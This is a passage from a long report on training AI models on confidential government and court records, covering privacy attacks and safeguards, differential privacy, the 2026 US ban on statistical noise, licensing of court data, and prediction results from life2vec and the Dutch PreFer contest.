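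The expected level of testing depends on who can reach the model. A model that only employees can use faces fewer plausible attacks than one that anybody can download. Regulators should look at how the developer chose and reduced the data, whether training used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks. A good result is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried. The EDPB also asks for documentation, including the ratio of training data to weights. The Dutch requirement of ten observations per parameter applies the same idea more crudely. A developer who can't demonstrate anonymity has failed the duty to show compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

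The EDPB also considered a developer who trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to that operation, and the earlier violation should not affect it, though the regulator can still punish the unlawful training. This position gives developers a good reason to invest in privacy techniques, but a person whose hospital record went into the training data unlawfully may have no claim over the finished model.

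### Keeping the model inside or checking it before release

The simplest safeguard is to leave the model where the records are, as with life2vec. Approved researchers can then study it under the same rules as the data, and the operator can delete it, but hospitals and other researchers can't use it. The operator could keep the weights and answer outside queries, but membership inference requires only the answers, so the operator would have to limit the number of queries and the detail in each answer, for instance by returning "high risk" instead of a probability of 71.38 per cent.

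If researchers want to take a model's weights out of a secure data environment, someone has to check them first. British researchers have done much of the practical work on these checks. In 2022 a project called GRAIMATTER published recommendations for the environments' operators. It started from the view that disclosure rules for tables do not work for models, because some models contain records outright. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts by comparing a new patient with stored training patients, so anyone who receives the model receives those patients' data. A decision tree sorts people into ever smaller groups, and if a final group contains one person, the tree discloses that person's outcome. GRAIMATTER recommended that researchers give the operator the exact data used for training and testing, so that staff can attack the model themselves before deciding whether to release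 it.

A follow-up project, SACRO, built software for these checks in 2023. One part compares ordinary tables and regressions with the operator's rules and recommends to a human checker whether to approve them. Another part warns researchers when they choose risky model settings, such as allowing very small final groups in a decision tree, and runs membership inference and other attacks on the finished model.

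Shadow-model attacks can take a lot of computing time because they need many trained copies of a model. If one copy takes four days to train, as Foresight did, training a hundred on the same machine would take more than a year. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* proposes checks of a tree model's settings and structure that take little computing time, so that staff need to attack only the models that look risky. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is safe. A better attack may also appear five years after a model's release, whereas a table of large counts is unlikely to become much more revealing.

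### Synthetic data

Researchers can also keep both the records and the model inside the secure environment and release synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones. A generator learns the patterns in the Danish registers and produces invented residents with plausible jobs, incomes and illnesses. Outside teams can use this data to write and debug code before they apply for access.

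A generator of synthetic records is itself a trained model, so it can also memorise personal data. *When Tables Leak* (2025) describes an attack on tables generated by language models, which exploits strings the models memorised from real rows. If only one woman in the real data has a particular unusual income and three known delivery dates, a generator that copies those details reveals a real person in a supposedly invented record. Removing such unusual combinations makes the data safer, but the data then no longer include people like her.

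Synthetic data also contain only the relationships that the generator learned. A researcher who finds a link between a drug and a later illness in synthetic records can't know whether the link is real. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, therefore recommend combining synthetic data with a validation process, in which staff run the finished analysis on the confidential records and return a checked result. Validation matters even more for testing an AI model, because a good score on synthetic patients may only show that the model and the generator learned the same common patterns.

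### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits disclosure mathematically, without predicting which attack somebody will try. A procedure M, which might be a count or an entire training run, satisfies it if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including Maja's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without it. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more protection. At ε = 0 the result can't depend on her record or, by the same argument, on anyone else's, so it is useless.

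Procedures meet the limit by adding random noise. Suppose four hairdressers in a village have been diagnosed with depression and the statistical office wants to publish the number. One person can change the count by at most one. With a standard type of noise and ε = 1, the published figure will typically be off by about one, so a reader who sees "5" can't be sure whether a particular hairdresser has the diagnosis.

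The formula also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of results that would lead an attacker to declare that Maja was in the data. The false-positive rate is the chance that the attacker declares this when she wasn't. If she was, the chance that the attacker declares it can't exceed e^ε times that rate. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 2.718 × 0.1, or about 0.27 per cent. The attacker would identify at most about 27 of 10,000 members, while wrongly naming 10 of 10,000 non-members. At ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is 298 per cent, which has no effect because an attacker can't identify more than 100 per cent of members.

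To apply this to a neural network, developers have the program calculate how each person's record would adjust the weights and cap the size of that adjustment. The program then adds up the capped adjustments and adds noise to the total before changing the weights. This method usually needs a second number, δ (delta), a very small allowance added to the right-hand side of the formula. Developers also have to treat a person's whole history as one unit. If the program caps each hospital visit separately, the guarantee covers one visit and gives much less protection to a person with hundreds of visits.

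Developers often train neural networks at values around 8, because smaller ones damage accuracy more. Such models usually resist real attacks far better than the formula guarantees, since the formula allows for an attacker who knows every other record and watches every step of training. But a developer who counts on that extra resistance is relying on experiments, as with a model trained without noise. PrivTab, the method tested on the maternal health records, kept even the most vulnerable patient much closer to perfect privacy at all six privacy levels than the two models without noise did.

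### What noise costs small groups

The noise added to a count doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it distorts figures for small groups more. An error of one person is trivial in a town with 10,000 cases but is a 25 per cent error in a village with four. Among 20 patients at a rural clinic, the same error changes a rate by 5 percentage points.

For a fixed total ε, the error in each published result grows with the number of results, because they share that total. If the office wants an overall ε of 1 for 100 counts about the same people, the simplest accounting gives each count an ε of 0.01, and the typical error rises to 100 people. Better accounting and combining related tables reduce this error considerably, but no method allows an agency to publish unlimited detail about small places with high accuracy and strong privacy.

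In model training, the cap and the noise both reduce accuracy more for minorities. People with unusual histories tend to cause the largest adjustments, so the cap removes more of what the model could learn from them, and noise easily hides patterns that come from few people. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that accuracy fell most for underrepresented groups. A model that classified people's gender from photographs was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

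This undercuts one of the main arguments for using government records. Researchers want whole-population data partly because it includes people with rare diseases, and a strict ε obscures those people's contribution first. A looser ε would recover some accuracy for these patients, but they are also the easiest to recognise and could be harmed most by a weak guarantee. Leaving the model inside the environment avoids the loss of accuracy but prevents wider use, which may be the better choice for a rare-disease model that a few specialist hospitals need.

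### The American ban on noise in census statistics

The US Census Bureau became the best-known user of differential privacy with its 2020 census. Johnson and Bowen describe how the bureau had earlier simulated an attack on its 2010 tables and reconstructed the household records behind nearly two-thirds of its estimates for census blocks, the smallest areas it reports. Adding noise in 2020, rather than publishing much less detail, let the bureau keep more tables and state how much the protection affected them.

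Critics disputed both the privacy threat and the bureau's protection against it. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, calculated that chance alone would explain most of the matches in the bureau's experiment. The protection was also weaker than its reputation suggested, because the bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts. A limit that high rules out almost no attack on a person's complete record.

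On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce prohibited two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from using noise in any statistical product. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, requires both to prefer coarsening, which means rounding numbers, merging groups or giving ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort.

The order does not mention synthetic data, but at a statistics conference in August the bureau's leaders said they read the ban as covering most synthetic data, differential privacy and the older practice of swapping records between areas. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises that session. The bureau still allows synthetic data for purposes such as testing code, but not as the final published product. It also still allows random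 subsampling and randomly rounding up or down.

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary objective, and the bureau's officials added that noise threatens public trust because it changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. They called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality a policy question, and said the department had now given accuracy priority. Their argument has some merit, since a published range of "0 to 10" can be true where a noisy count of 12 is false because the real count is 11. But the range is less useful, and coarsening alone gives weak protection against people who work out hidden figures by subtraction. If the bureau publishes a county total and the figures for every town except one, anyone can calculate the missing figure, so the bureau has to withhold or merge others to protect it.

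Critics object to the process as well as the result. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' own experts. Several statisticians at the conference accepted that the department may prioritize accuracy but argued that the choice of method is a technical matter for the agencies. Jarosz and colleagues expect less privacy, less usable data, or both, and found that officials supported the order with anecdotes but no solid research. They also report that leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as a reason to drop race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main form.

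The order may not cover AI models. It defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, whereas differentially private training adds them to weight updates. Under its broader reading of the order, the bureau probably still could not publish a differentially private model as an official product. Research from the secure centres is exempt, so an outside team could presumably train such a model there and ask to release it.

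The largest effect so far is on the American Community Survey, the bureau's annual household survey. On 4 August the bureau indefinitely delayed the one-year results for 2025. The five-year results will change gradually, and the first edition entirely without noise will cover 2025 to 2029. Agreements with 12 states for data on jobs and employers require noise, so the bureau may have to renegotiate them. The main economic indicators should change little, because their producers can return to older methods.

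Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any product, but a product can continue with much less data in it. Officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980, when it had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age and block-level figures for only some areas. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), noise had allowed the bureau to publish more data for smaller places. People who need that detail may have to apply to the secure research centres, and users worry about the expense and the queues, especially for smaller institutions.

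## Court records and other records that are already public

Secure environments, release checks and added noise protect records that agencies keep confidential, but courts publish many of their records, and developers can often download them without asking permission. Under American law, this public availability is nearly enough to allow developers to train a model on them. The Privacy Act does not apply to courts, and California's consumer privacy law exempts information lawfully obtained from public government records. California's legislators originally limited that exemption to uses compatible with the reason for publication, but they removed the limit in 2019, before the law took effect.

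In Europe, publication gives others much less freedom to use a record. A name in a published judgment is still personal data under the GDPR. Article 10 lets people outside official bodies process data on criminal convictions only where a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The GDPR relaxes its rules on health and other sensitive data when the person concerned has plainly made the data public herself, but this exception does not apply when a court publishes such details in her divorce judgment.

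### Judgments, dockets, filings and criminal-history files

Suppose a landlord sues Ruth, an American tenant, for unpaid rent. The court opens a docket, a running list of the steps in the case, with both names, the dates and entries such as "complaint filed". The docket doesn't include her reason for not paying. Another landlord who finds it may refuse to rent to her, even if she won the case.

Filings are the documents the two sides send to the court. The landlord's complaint may accuse Ruth of things that no judge ever examines, and she may reply with a hospital bill and a letter from her doctor. American federal courts require lawyers to shorten social security and bank account numbers to the last four digits and children's names to initials. Court clerks don't have to check the lawyers' work, and the medical details stay in.

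A judgment is the judge's decision, usually with reasons. Judgments are the most useful of these records for training a language model because they are long, careful prose that applies rules to facts. They also repeat the personal facts the judge relied on, which in an asylum or family case can include details of violence or sexuality. Many cases end in a settlement or guilty plea and never produce a judgment.

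A criminal-history file covers a person rather than a case. Police or a state agency compiles it from arrests, charges and outcomes in many places, so it can include an arrest at 19 that never led to a conviction. Agencies usually restrict access to the full file, but reporters can rebuild parts of it from public sources, as they did in Broward County, Florida, to test the COMPAS risk score.

### Practical obscurity

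In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the FBI could refuse to give journalists a person's criminal-history file, even if every entry in it was public somewhere. The journalists had asked for the file on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Entries scattered across courthouses and police stations are hard to find, and a single computerised summary ends what the court called their "practical obscurity".

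The idea is about how much work a search takes. If a clerk needs an hour to check one county's files for Ruth's name, checking all of the roughly 3,100 American counties would take more than a year of full-time work, which nobody would do to vet a tenant. With a bulk download, the same search takes seconds, and running it on every tenant in the country takes no more work.

Some governments have deliberately restored obstacles to looking up public records. Norway publishes every taxpayer's income, but since 2014 taxpayers have been able to see who looked them up, and searches have fallen sharply. In February 2025 Sweden's Supreme Court ruled that data protection law can bar the bulk release of criminal judgments to a company that runs a searchable database.

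A language model is a worse search tool than a database, and it can also attribute a crime to the wrong person. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years, as the culprit in some of them. His name had appeared beside the crimes in his articles. A model could make the same mistake about the lawyers, witnesses and victims whose names appear in court records alongside those of defendants.

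### The American collections

Nobody owns the copyright in an American judge's opinion. The Supreme Court established this in the nineteenth century and confirmed it in 2020. Lawyers may own the copyright in their filings.

Two collections supply most of the court text available for free. The Caselaw Access Project, at Harvard Law School's library, scanned about 40 million pages of printed reports containing some 6.7 million decisions. A company paid for the scanning in return for limits on bulk use that ended in 2024. CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, adds newer opinions and an archive of dockets and filings donated by users of PACER, the federal courts' paid system. PACER charges 10 cents a page, which keeps filings that nobody has donated somewhat obscure.

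In 2022 Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford used CourtListener's data in the Pile of Law, a collection of about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text. They argued that developers could learn what to filter out of training data by studying the courts' long-standing rules on when to use initials or seal a file. In June 2025 a group led by researchers at EleutherAI and the University of Toronto released the Common Pile, which includes both the Harvard and the CourtListener opinions. The group trained two language models on it, each with 7 billion weights.

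### The ROSS ruling

The freedom to use opinions doesn't extend to what publishers add to them. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in a decision. Its competitor ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. To train it, ROSS had a contractor write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

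The trial judge compared 2,830 Westlaw headnotes with the memos and the court opinions. For 2,243 of them, the memo's question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding of infringement on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that headnotes are creative enough for copyright. The court also held that ROSS's use was not fair because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw.

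The Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some merit, since Westlaw tells its editors to follow the court's language in general. But the 2,243 headnotes at issue were the ones where the editors' wording differed from the judge's.

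The ruling does not affect developers who pretrain language models on the opinions themselves. But it makes the next stage of training more expensive, because a developer who wants question-and-answer pairs has to pay lawyers to write them from the opinions. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, can use its own headnotes to train its AI search tool. ROSS's system did not generate new text, so the ruling does not settle how the law applies to chatbots.

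### The English licence for computational analysis

English judgments are Crown copyright, which gives the British government control over their reuse that American courts lack. The National Archives has published judgments on its Find Case Law website since April 2022. Anyone may read, quote and sell them under the *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, but the licence excludes computational analysis and indexing by search engines. Users need a separate free licence for bulk processing, including AI training, according to the National Archives' *When you need permission*.

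Applicants answer 29 questions and explain how they will meet the nine principles in the National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence*. One principle distinguishes "publicly available" from "readily available" information, which is the same idea as practical obscurity. Others require licensees to guard against identifying anonymised people by combining clues, to acknowledge that the collection is incomplete, and to respect the dignity of the courts.

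By April 2025 the National Archives had granted 34 five-year licences and six one-year research licences, and had refused one application, according to its *Find case law licenses*. Licensees include LexisNexis and several universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya planned to train a small language model and publish it. Universities may not need the licence, because British copyright law already allows anyone with lawful access to a work to analyse it computationally for non-commercial research.

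The refused applicant wanted to tell members of the public, yes or no, whether a named person had a record of serious crime. The National Archives' *Transactional and R&D licences* explains that a "no" would mean little when many judgments are missing, that the tool could be wrong, and that it might undermine the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, which lets people leave some old convictions behind. Yet the archive licensed Liga Zakon, a legal information company whose users can see when the same individual appears in different rulings. A prospective employer could learn much the same from either product. Errors in the refused tool would be more harmful because it would give a yes-or-no answer, but both products make a person's past cases similarly easy to find.

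The National Archives enforces its licences lightly. When asked how it monitors compliance, it described a register of licences with expiry dates and a mailing list for notifying licensees of withdrawn judgments. Its template for five-year licences requires licensees to remove any judgment that the website no longer carries. A search service can do this quickly, but the wording does not make clear whether a company that has already trained a model on the judgment must do anything about the model's weights.

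### The Courtsdesk dispute

Judgments leave out most of what happens in England's magistrates' courts, which handle the great majority of criminal cases. In 2020 the courts service, HMCTS, began giving these courts' registers to Courtsdesk, a company that made them searchable for journalists. On 19 November 2025 HMCTS told Courtsdesk to delete its entire archive, which the company's founder, Leahy, put at 4.8 million records in *Between a Rock and a Hard Case*.

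The reason was that Courtsdesk had shared data with an AI company, including names, addresses and dates of birth, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Law Reporting* (2026). In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Court Reporting Data* (2026), Lord Keen, a Conservative, argued that the AI firm was a subcontractor and so not a third party in data protection law. He also said the ministry's own data protection officer had found no grounds for reporting a breach to the regulator. The minister, Baroness Levitt, said Courtsdesk had received the records only to pass them to journalists, who know the rules on contempt of court. Another peer said the AI tests had run in an encrypted space that was wiped every 24 hours.

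Courtsdesk may have kept the data safe and still broken an agreement not to pass it on without permission. Wiggin's *Open Justice* reports that the government withdrew the deletion order. In July 2026 the government opened a licensing scheme for court lists, the published schedules of hearings. HMCTS (2026) requires a licence for any bulk processing that needs a machine, but not for manual work, however many records a person reads. According to the Law Gazette, applicants with high-risk plans, such as predicting outcomes for clients or profiling judges, can get only a one-year experimental licence and can't release the product.

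### The German justice ministries' model

German courts remove the parties' names before they publish a decision, and they publish few. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann estimated in 2021 that less than 1 per cent of lower-court decisions are published anywhere. Bavaria began a project in May 2026 to anonymise and publish 50,000 decisions with the help of AI, according to Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association. Bitkom argues that EU rules on AI increasingly require complete public data for systems used in the courts. In beck-aktuell's *Öffentlicher Zugang zu Gerichtsurteilen* (2026), Olaf Meyer warns that the number of judgments doesn't always determine their value for AI.

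Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are also building a language model for judges, called GSJ, with the universities of Cologne and Munich. It relies on case files that have never been public. The model is meant to draft the factual part of a judgment, arrange events on a timeline and show where the two sides disagree. About 10,000 files on traffic accidents and tenancy are available, and six law graduates are marking them up to show how a judge works through a case. The ministries excluded sensitive areas such as criminal, family and medical negligence cases.

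*Training eines Sprachmodells in der Justiz* (Paal and Radtke, 2026) assesses the plan for the Bavarian ministry. The project's anonymisation software catches 94 to 96 per cent of names, addresses and similar identifiers in judgments, and 68 to 96 per cent of other details such as case numbers. At 95 per cent, it would miss an average of one identifying mention in a judgment that contains 20. If the misses were independent, about 36 per cent of such judgments would have them all removed. The software may miss more in case files because they contain handwriting and poor scans. Case files also raise a copyright problem because German law excludes court decisions from copyright but not lawyers' submissions.

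The project had planned to test a model in the first three quarters of 2026. By April 2026 the team had demonstrated software for judges that ran on an existing open model, and the first results on real files were promising. The team had not yet trained GSJ itself because it was still checking the anonymisation, according to the Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Wie ist der aktuelle Stand bei KI-Themen in der Justiz NRW?* (2026).

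### France's ban on profiling judges

French courts also remove the parties' names but usually leave the judges' names in. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures showing that some administrative judges rejected nearly all appeals against deportation while others rejected far fewer. A law of March 2019 then made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identity of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional behaviour. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could be used to pressure them or to seek out a favourable court.

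The words "or effect" matter for language models because a developer who trains on French judgments to improve legal drafting does not intend to profile anyone, but users might ask the finished model which judge is strictest. Deleting judges' names from the training text is the obvious precaution, but it also removes the information that Benesty used.

### Whether open justice includes machine reading

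Supporters of open machine reading argue that courts are open so that the public can check how judges use their power. A reporter in the gallery can check one trial, but finding out whether courts in two cities punish the same offence differently takes thousands of cases. Most of that checking won't happen if people may read the records but not analyse them by computer. Restrictions also favour companies such as Thomson Reuters that already hold large archives. A licensing office that requires respect for the courts' dignity has some power to choose the courts' critics, though the National Archives' record of one refusal and 40 grants is little evidence that it has used its power that way.

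The argument justifies computing on records of what courts do, but it gives much less support to computing on information about Ruth, because her name doesn't help the public assess whether the judge was fair. The objection based on bulk use is strongest against dockets and criminal-history files, which are about the person and which, in searchable form, mainly help people who want to look her up. It is weaker against training on judgments, because replacing "Ruth" with "the tenant" leaves the legal reasoning in a rent dispute intact. Removing names costs money and misses some, as the German figures show, and unusual facts can still identify people. But it answers most of the objection and still lets people compare judges, whose names stay in the record. French law also removes the parties' names but forbids comparing judges, which gives up much of the purpose of open justice.

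In the United States, the names in court records are already public. If a court seals a case next year, CourtListener can take down its copy, but nobody can recall the copies in downloaded collections or retrain every model that used them. The effective time to remove a name is before publication, and American courts leave that mostly to the lawyers who file the documents.

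## What training on whole-population records adds to prediction

The main argument for the effort of opening confidential records safely is that a model trained on a whole population can learn things that a model trained on other data can't. Registers could help a model because they cover millions of people, link different parts of each person's life, and include people who would never answer a questionnaire. Danish and Dutch researchers have measured what linkage and large numbers add to predictions about individual lives. The value of including everyone is harder to see in their results, which mostly give one score for the whole population.

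### life2vec and early death

Savcisens and colleagues wanted to predict which middle-aged Danes would die within four years of 1 January 2016. They wrote each resident's job, income and hospital records from 2008 to 2015 as a dated sequence of codes, as in Maja's example. The vocabulary has about 2,000 different codes. Each sequence can be up to 2,560 codes long, and the program drops the oldest events from sequences that exceed this limit.

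Pretraining used no information about later deaths. The model learned to fill in hidden codes and to classify the order of events as intact, reversed or shuffled. After this stage, it represented every code as a list of 280 numbers, with similar lists for codes that play similar roles in people's lives. The list for stomach cancer was close to those for lung and colon cancer, although the model started with no information that these codes were related.

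The team added a component that condenses a whole sequence into 280 numbers and uses them to estimate the probability of death. Because deaths are rare at these ages, the team showed the model deaths and survivals about equally often during training. It also adjusted the training and the scores for residents whose outcomes were unknown because they had emigrated or disappeared. The preprint describes a group of 2.3 million people aged 35 to 55, but the published results include age groups up to 64.

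The team scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A model can't do well on it by predicting that everybody survives. The supplement to the published article gives these scores:

| Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Full sequence of events | 0.41 |
| Recurrent neural network, an older design for sequences | Full sequence of events | 0.37 |
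| Simple neural network | Yearly counts of each code | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | Yearly counts of each code | 0.15 |
| Life table | Age and sex | 0.06 |

life2vec beat every rival, but its lead over the recurrent network is small. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that it classified correctly, was 79 per cent against 78. That figure is also easy to misread. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 die, and a model classifies 79 per cent of both deaths and survivals correctly. It flags 79 of the people who die, along with 2,079 who don't.

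In the supplement, life2vec scored 0.32 with work and income records alone and 0.41 when linked hospital records were added. That gain of 0.09 is about twice the gain from replacing the recurrent network with life2vec's newer design. These comparisons don't vary the number of people, so they can't show whether the model needed millions of them. The team also did not test gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. This is a serious gap because boosted trees won the Dutch contest.

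Outsiders cannot test life2vec on their own data. Savcisens and colleagues state that the model is not for public use or distribution. They intend it only for research by academics based in Denmark and staff of Statistics Denmark, and they rule out using it to judge individuals or deploying it in government or business.

### Writing lives as text

The Book of Life software of Verhagen and colleagues writes a person's records as a biography, which is another way to keep detail that a flat table loses. In their example, James moved from Amsterdam to Leeuwarden in June 2019 and back in December. A table that records his home at the end of each year shows Amsterdam for both 2018 and 2019 and omits the moves, which a biography can state in two sentences.

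The researcher writes a "recipe" for the biographies that specifies which records and which other people to include, and how to word and order the entries. For example, a recipe might ask for a person's last five households and the birth year and sex of everyone who lived in them. It can also place a partner's biography inside the person's own. A desktop server wrote about 200 of the simplest biographies a second, but only about 20 a second when the biographies included housemates, addresses and jobs.

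To make predictions, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, hoping that its earlier training on internet text would help. The team had limited computing power, so it kept each biography to about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

### The PreFer results

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PreFer, the contest for which the team built this software. Entrants had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. The registers covered 5.9 million such people and included data on family, education, work, income, wealth, housing and networks of relatives, neighbours and colleagues. The organisers left out data on medical treatment and prescriptions because it was too sensitive.

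In the survey part of the contest, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 models. They used the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey that also asks about health, personality and whether people want children. Only 1,382 of its members in this age group had a known outcome. Twelve teams then worked on the registers and submitted 11 models. The organisers used different households for training and testing, so that models could not infer one partner's outcome from the other's.

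They ranked the models by F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who did have one. Take 1,000 residents, of whom 150 had a child. The best register model would flag about 175 people, 96 of them correctly. Its recall is 96 out of 150, or 64 per cent, and its precision is 96 out of 175, or 55 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

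F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) = 0.59

Accuracy is a poor measure of these predictions. A program that predicts that nobody will have a child is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the best register model. The program's F1 score is zero because it never predicts that anyone will have a child.

| Model | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
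| Logistic regression on age, sex, partner, education and existing children | Registers | 0.19 |
| Boosted trees (winner) | Registers | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on biographies | Registers | 0.57 |
| Transformer of the life2vec type | Registers | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression on stated plans for children | Survey | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees (winner) | Survey | 0.76 |
| The same winner without the questions about plans | Survey | 0.65 |

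The jump in F1 from 0.19 to 0.59 exaggerates what the registers added. F1 depends on the probability above which a model counts as predicting a birth. The winning team chose the cut-off that gave the best F1, while the organisers left the simple model's at 50 per cent, and that model gave few people a probability that high. The improvement is still substantial on a fairer measure that needs no cut-off. Given one person who had a child and one who didn't, the simple model gives the higher probability to the one who had a child 79 per cent of the time, and the winning model does so 89 per cent of the time.

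The newer methods did not improve on the boosted trees. The winning register model used about 100 variables that its team chose by hand. The life2vec-type transformer was trained on about 19 million life sequences and scored slightly lower. Its team built it after the deadline with extra computing time.

Llama's score is even weaker evidence in favour of text. Its biographies covered basic demographic details, the latest household and the last ten addresses, plus a short phrase giving the probability of a birth, already calculated by boosted trees. According to Sivak and colleagues, the team attributes most of the performance to that phrase, and biographies without it did worse in the team's own tests. Another entry, whose biographies included the winning model's probabilities, scored 0.50, below the 0.59 that the winner achieved on its own. These entries tested short biographies under tight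 computing limits, so longer ones with full job and health histories might do better.

One register file also contained some information about the outcomes being predicted. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples by the children they have later, so a few people's household type in 2020 reflected a birth in 2021. When the organisers removed the births this could affect, the winner's score fell only to 0.58 and Llama's to 0.54.

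### Why 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable

In the survey data, 22 per cent of people had a new child, against 15 per cent in the registers. The survey share was higher because, when people left the panel early, the organisers could count births already reported but could not confirm that the others had no child later, so they lost more people without a new child. F1 rises when the outcome is more common. If the best register model kept the same error rates in a group where 22 per cent had a child, its F1 would be about 0.65 instead of 0.59.

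Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They first used the registers to look up the missing outcomes of survey members in the training data, which lowered the share of parents there to 15 per cent. When they retrained the winning survey model on the corrected data, its F1 score fell to 0.68. They then removed parents at random from the test group until its share of parents also matched the registers, and the score fell to 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). That interval includes the register model's score of 0.59, so the corrected scores don't clearly show which model predicts better.

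In a more direct test, the organisers linked the 395 people in the survey's test group to their register entries and ran both models on them. The survey model's mean squared error was 0.09 and the register model's was 0.12, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The survey model may have had a small advantage because it was trained on members of the same panel, but it did at least as well as the register model despite being trained on fewer than 2,000 people rather than 4 million.

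The likely reason is that the survey asks people whether they want a child and when. A logistic regression on those answers alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the entries that used the survey scored higher. Tax and address records may show that someone has moved in with a partner and earns more than last year, but not that the couple has decided to wait before having a child.

### How many records are enough

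The organisers also retrained the winning register model on random samples of different sizes. It scored 0.50 with about as many people as the survey had and 0.59 with all 4 million, but adding people beyond about 100,000 improved the score only marginally. For this task, leaving almost all of a country's residents out of the training data would have reduced accuracy very little.

The curve describes one model with about 100 variables, and a model that learns from complete histories might keep improving for longer. One experiment suggests this. The organisers gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, which raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. When the register model used only variables that the survey also had, its predictions helped only after training on all 4 million people, and not after training on 1,600, 50,000 or 500,000. The score then reached 0.65,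 and the additional register variables accounted for the rest of the gain. This is weak evidence that the last few million records matter, because the test group had 395 people and a gain of 0.05 represents roughly half a dozen more correct predictions.

### How predictable births could be

Some of the prediction error may be impossible to remove. A couple who start trying for a baby in January 2021 may conceive that month or two years later, and no record can show which in advance. Sivak and colleagues estimated the effect of this chance by simulating people with the ages, partners and plans of real survey members. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, and the program randomly determined whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, using rates from medical research. It also included some births from failed contraception.

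The researchers then trained a model that had the age, partner and true plans of every simulated person, so any mistake it made was due to chance. Its F1 on the simulated register population was 0.96 if contraceptive failure caused 1 per cent of births and 0.88 if it caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of unplanned births in the Netherlands. For the survey, the corresponding scores were 0.94 and 0.86.

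The best real models score far below these ceilings, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of their error. The real ceiling is probably lower, because in the simulation nobody changes their mind, splits up or delays, and the model has everyone's plans, which registers don't contain. A model that uses only register data therefore can't be expected to reach 0.88, however many people it learns from. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of parents, which suggests that the records lack the information needed to find them.

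### Other outcomes and smaller datasets

Births are a single outcome, and others may be easier or harder to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes in an American study of children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000. They used information from birth to age nine to predict facts about the children and their families at 15, such as school suspensions, health and household income. The data had more than 15,000 variables, and the team trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

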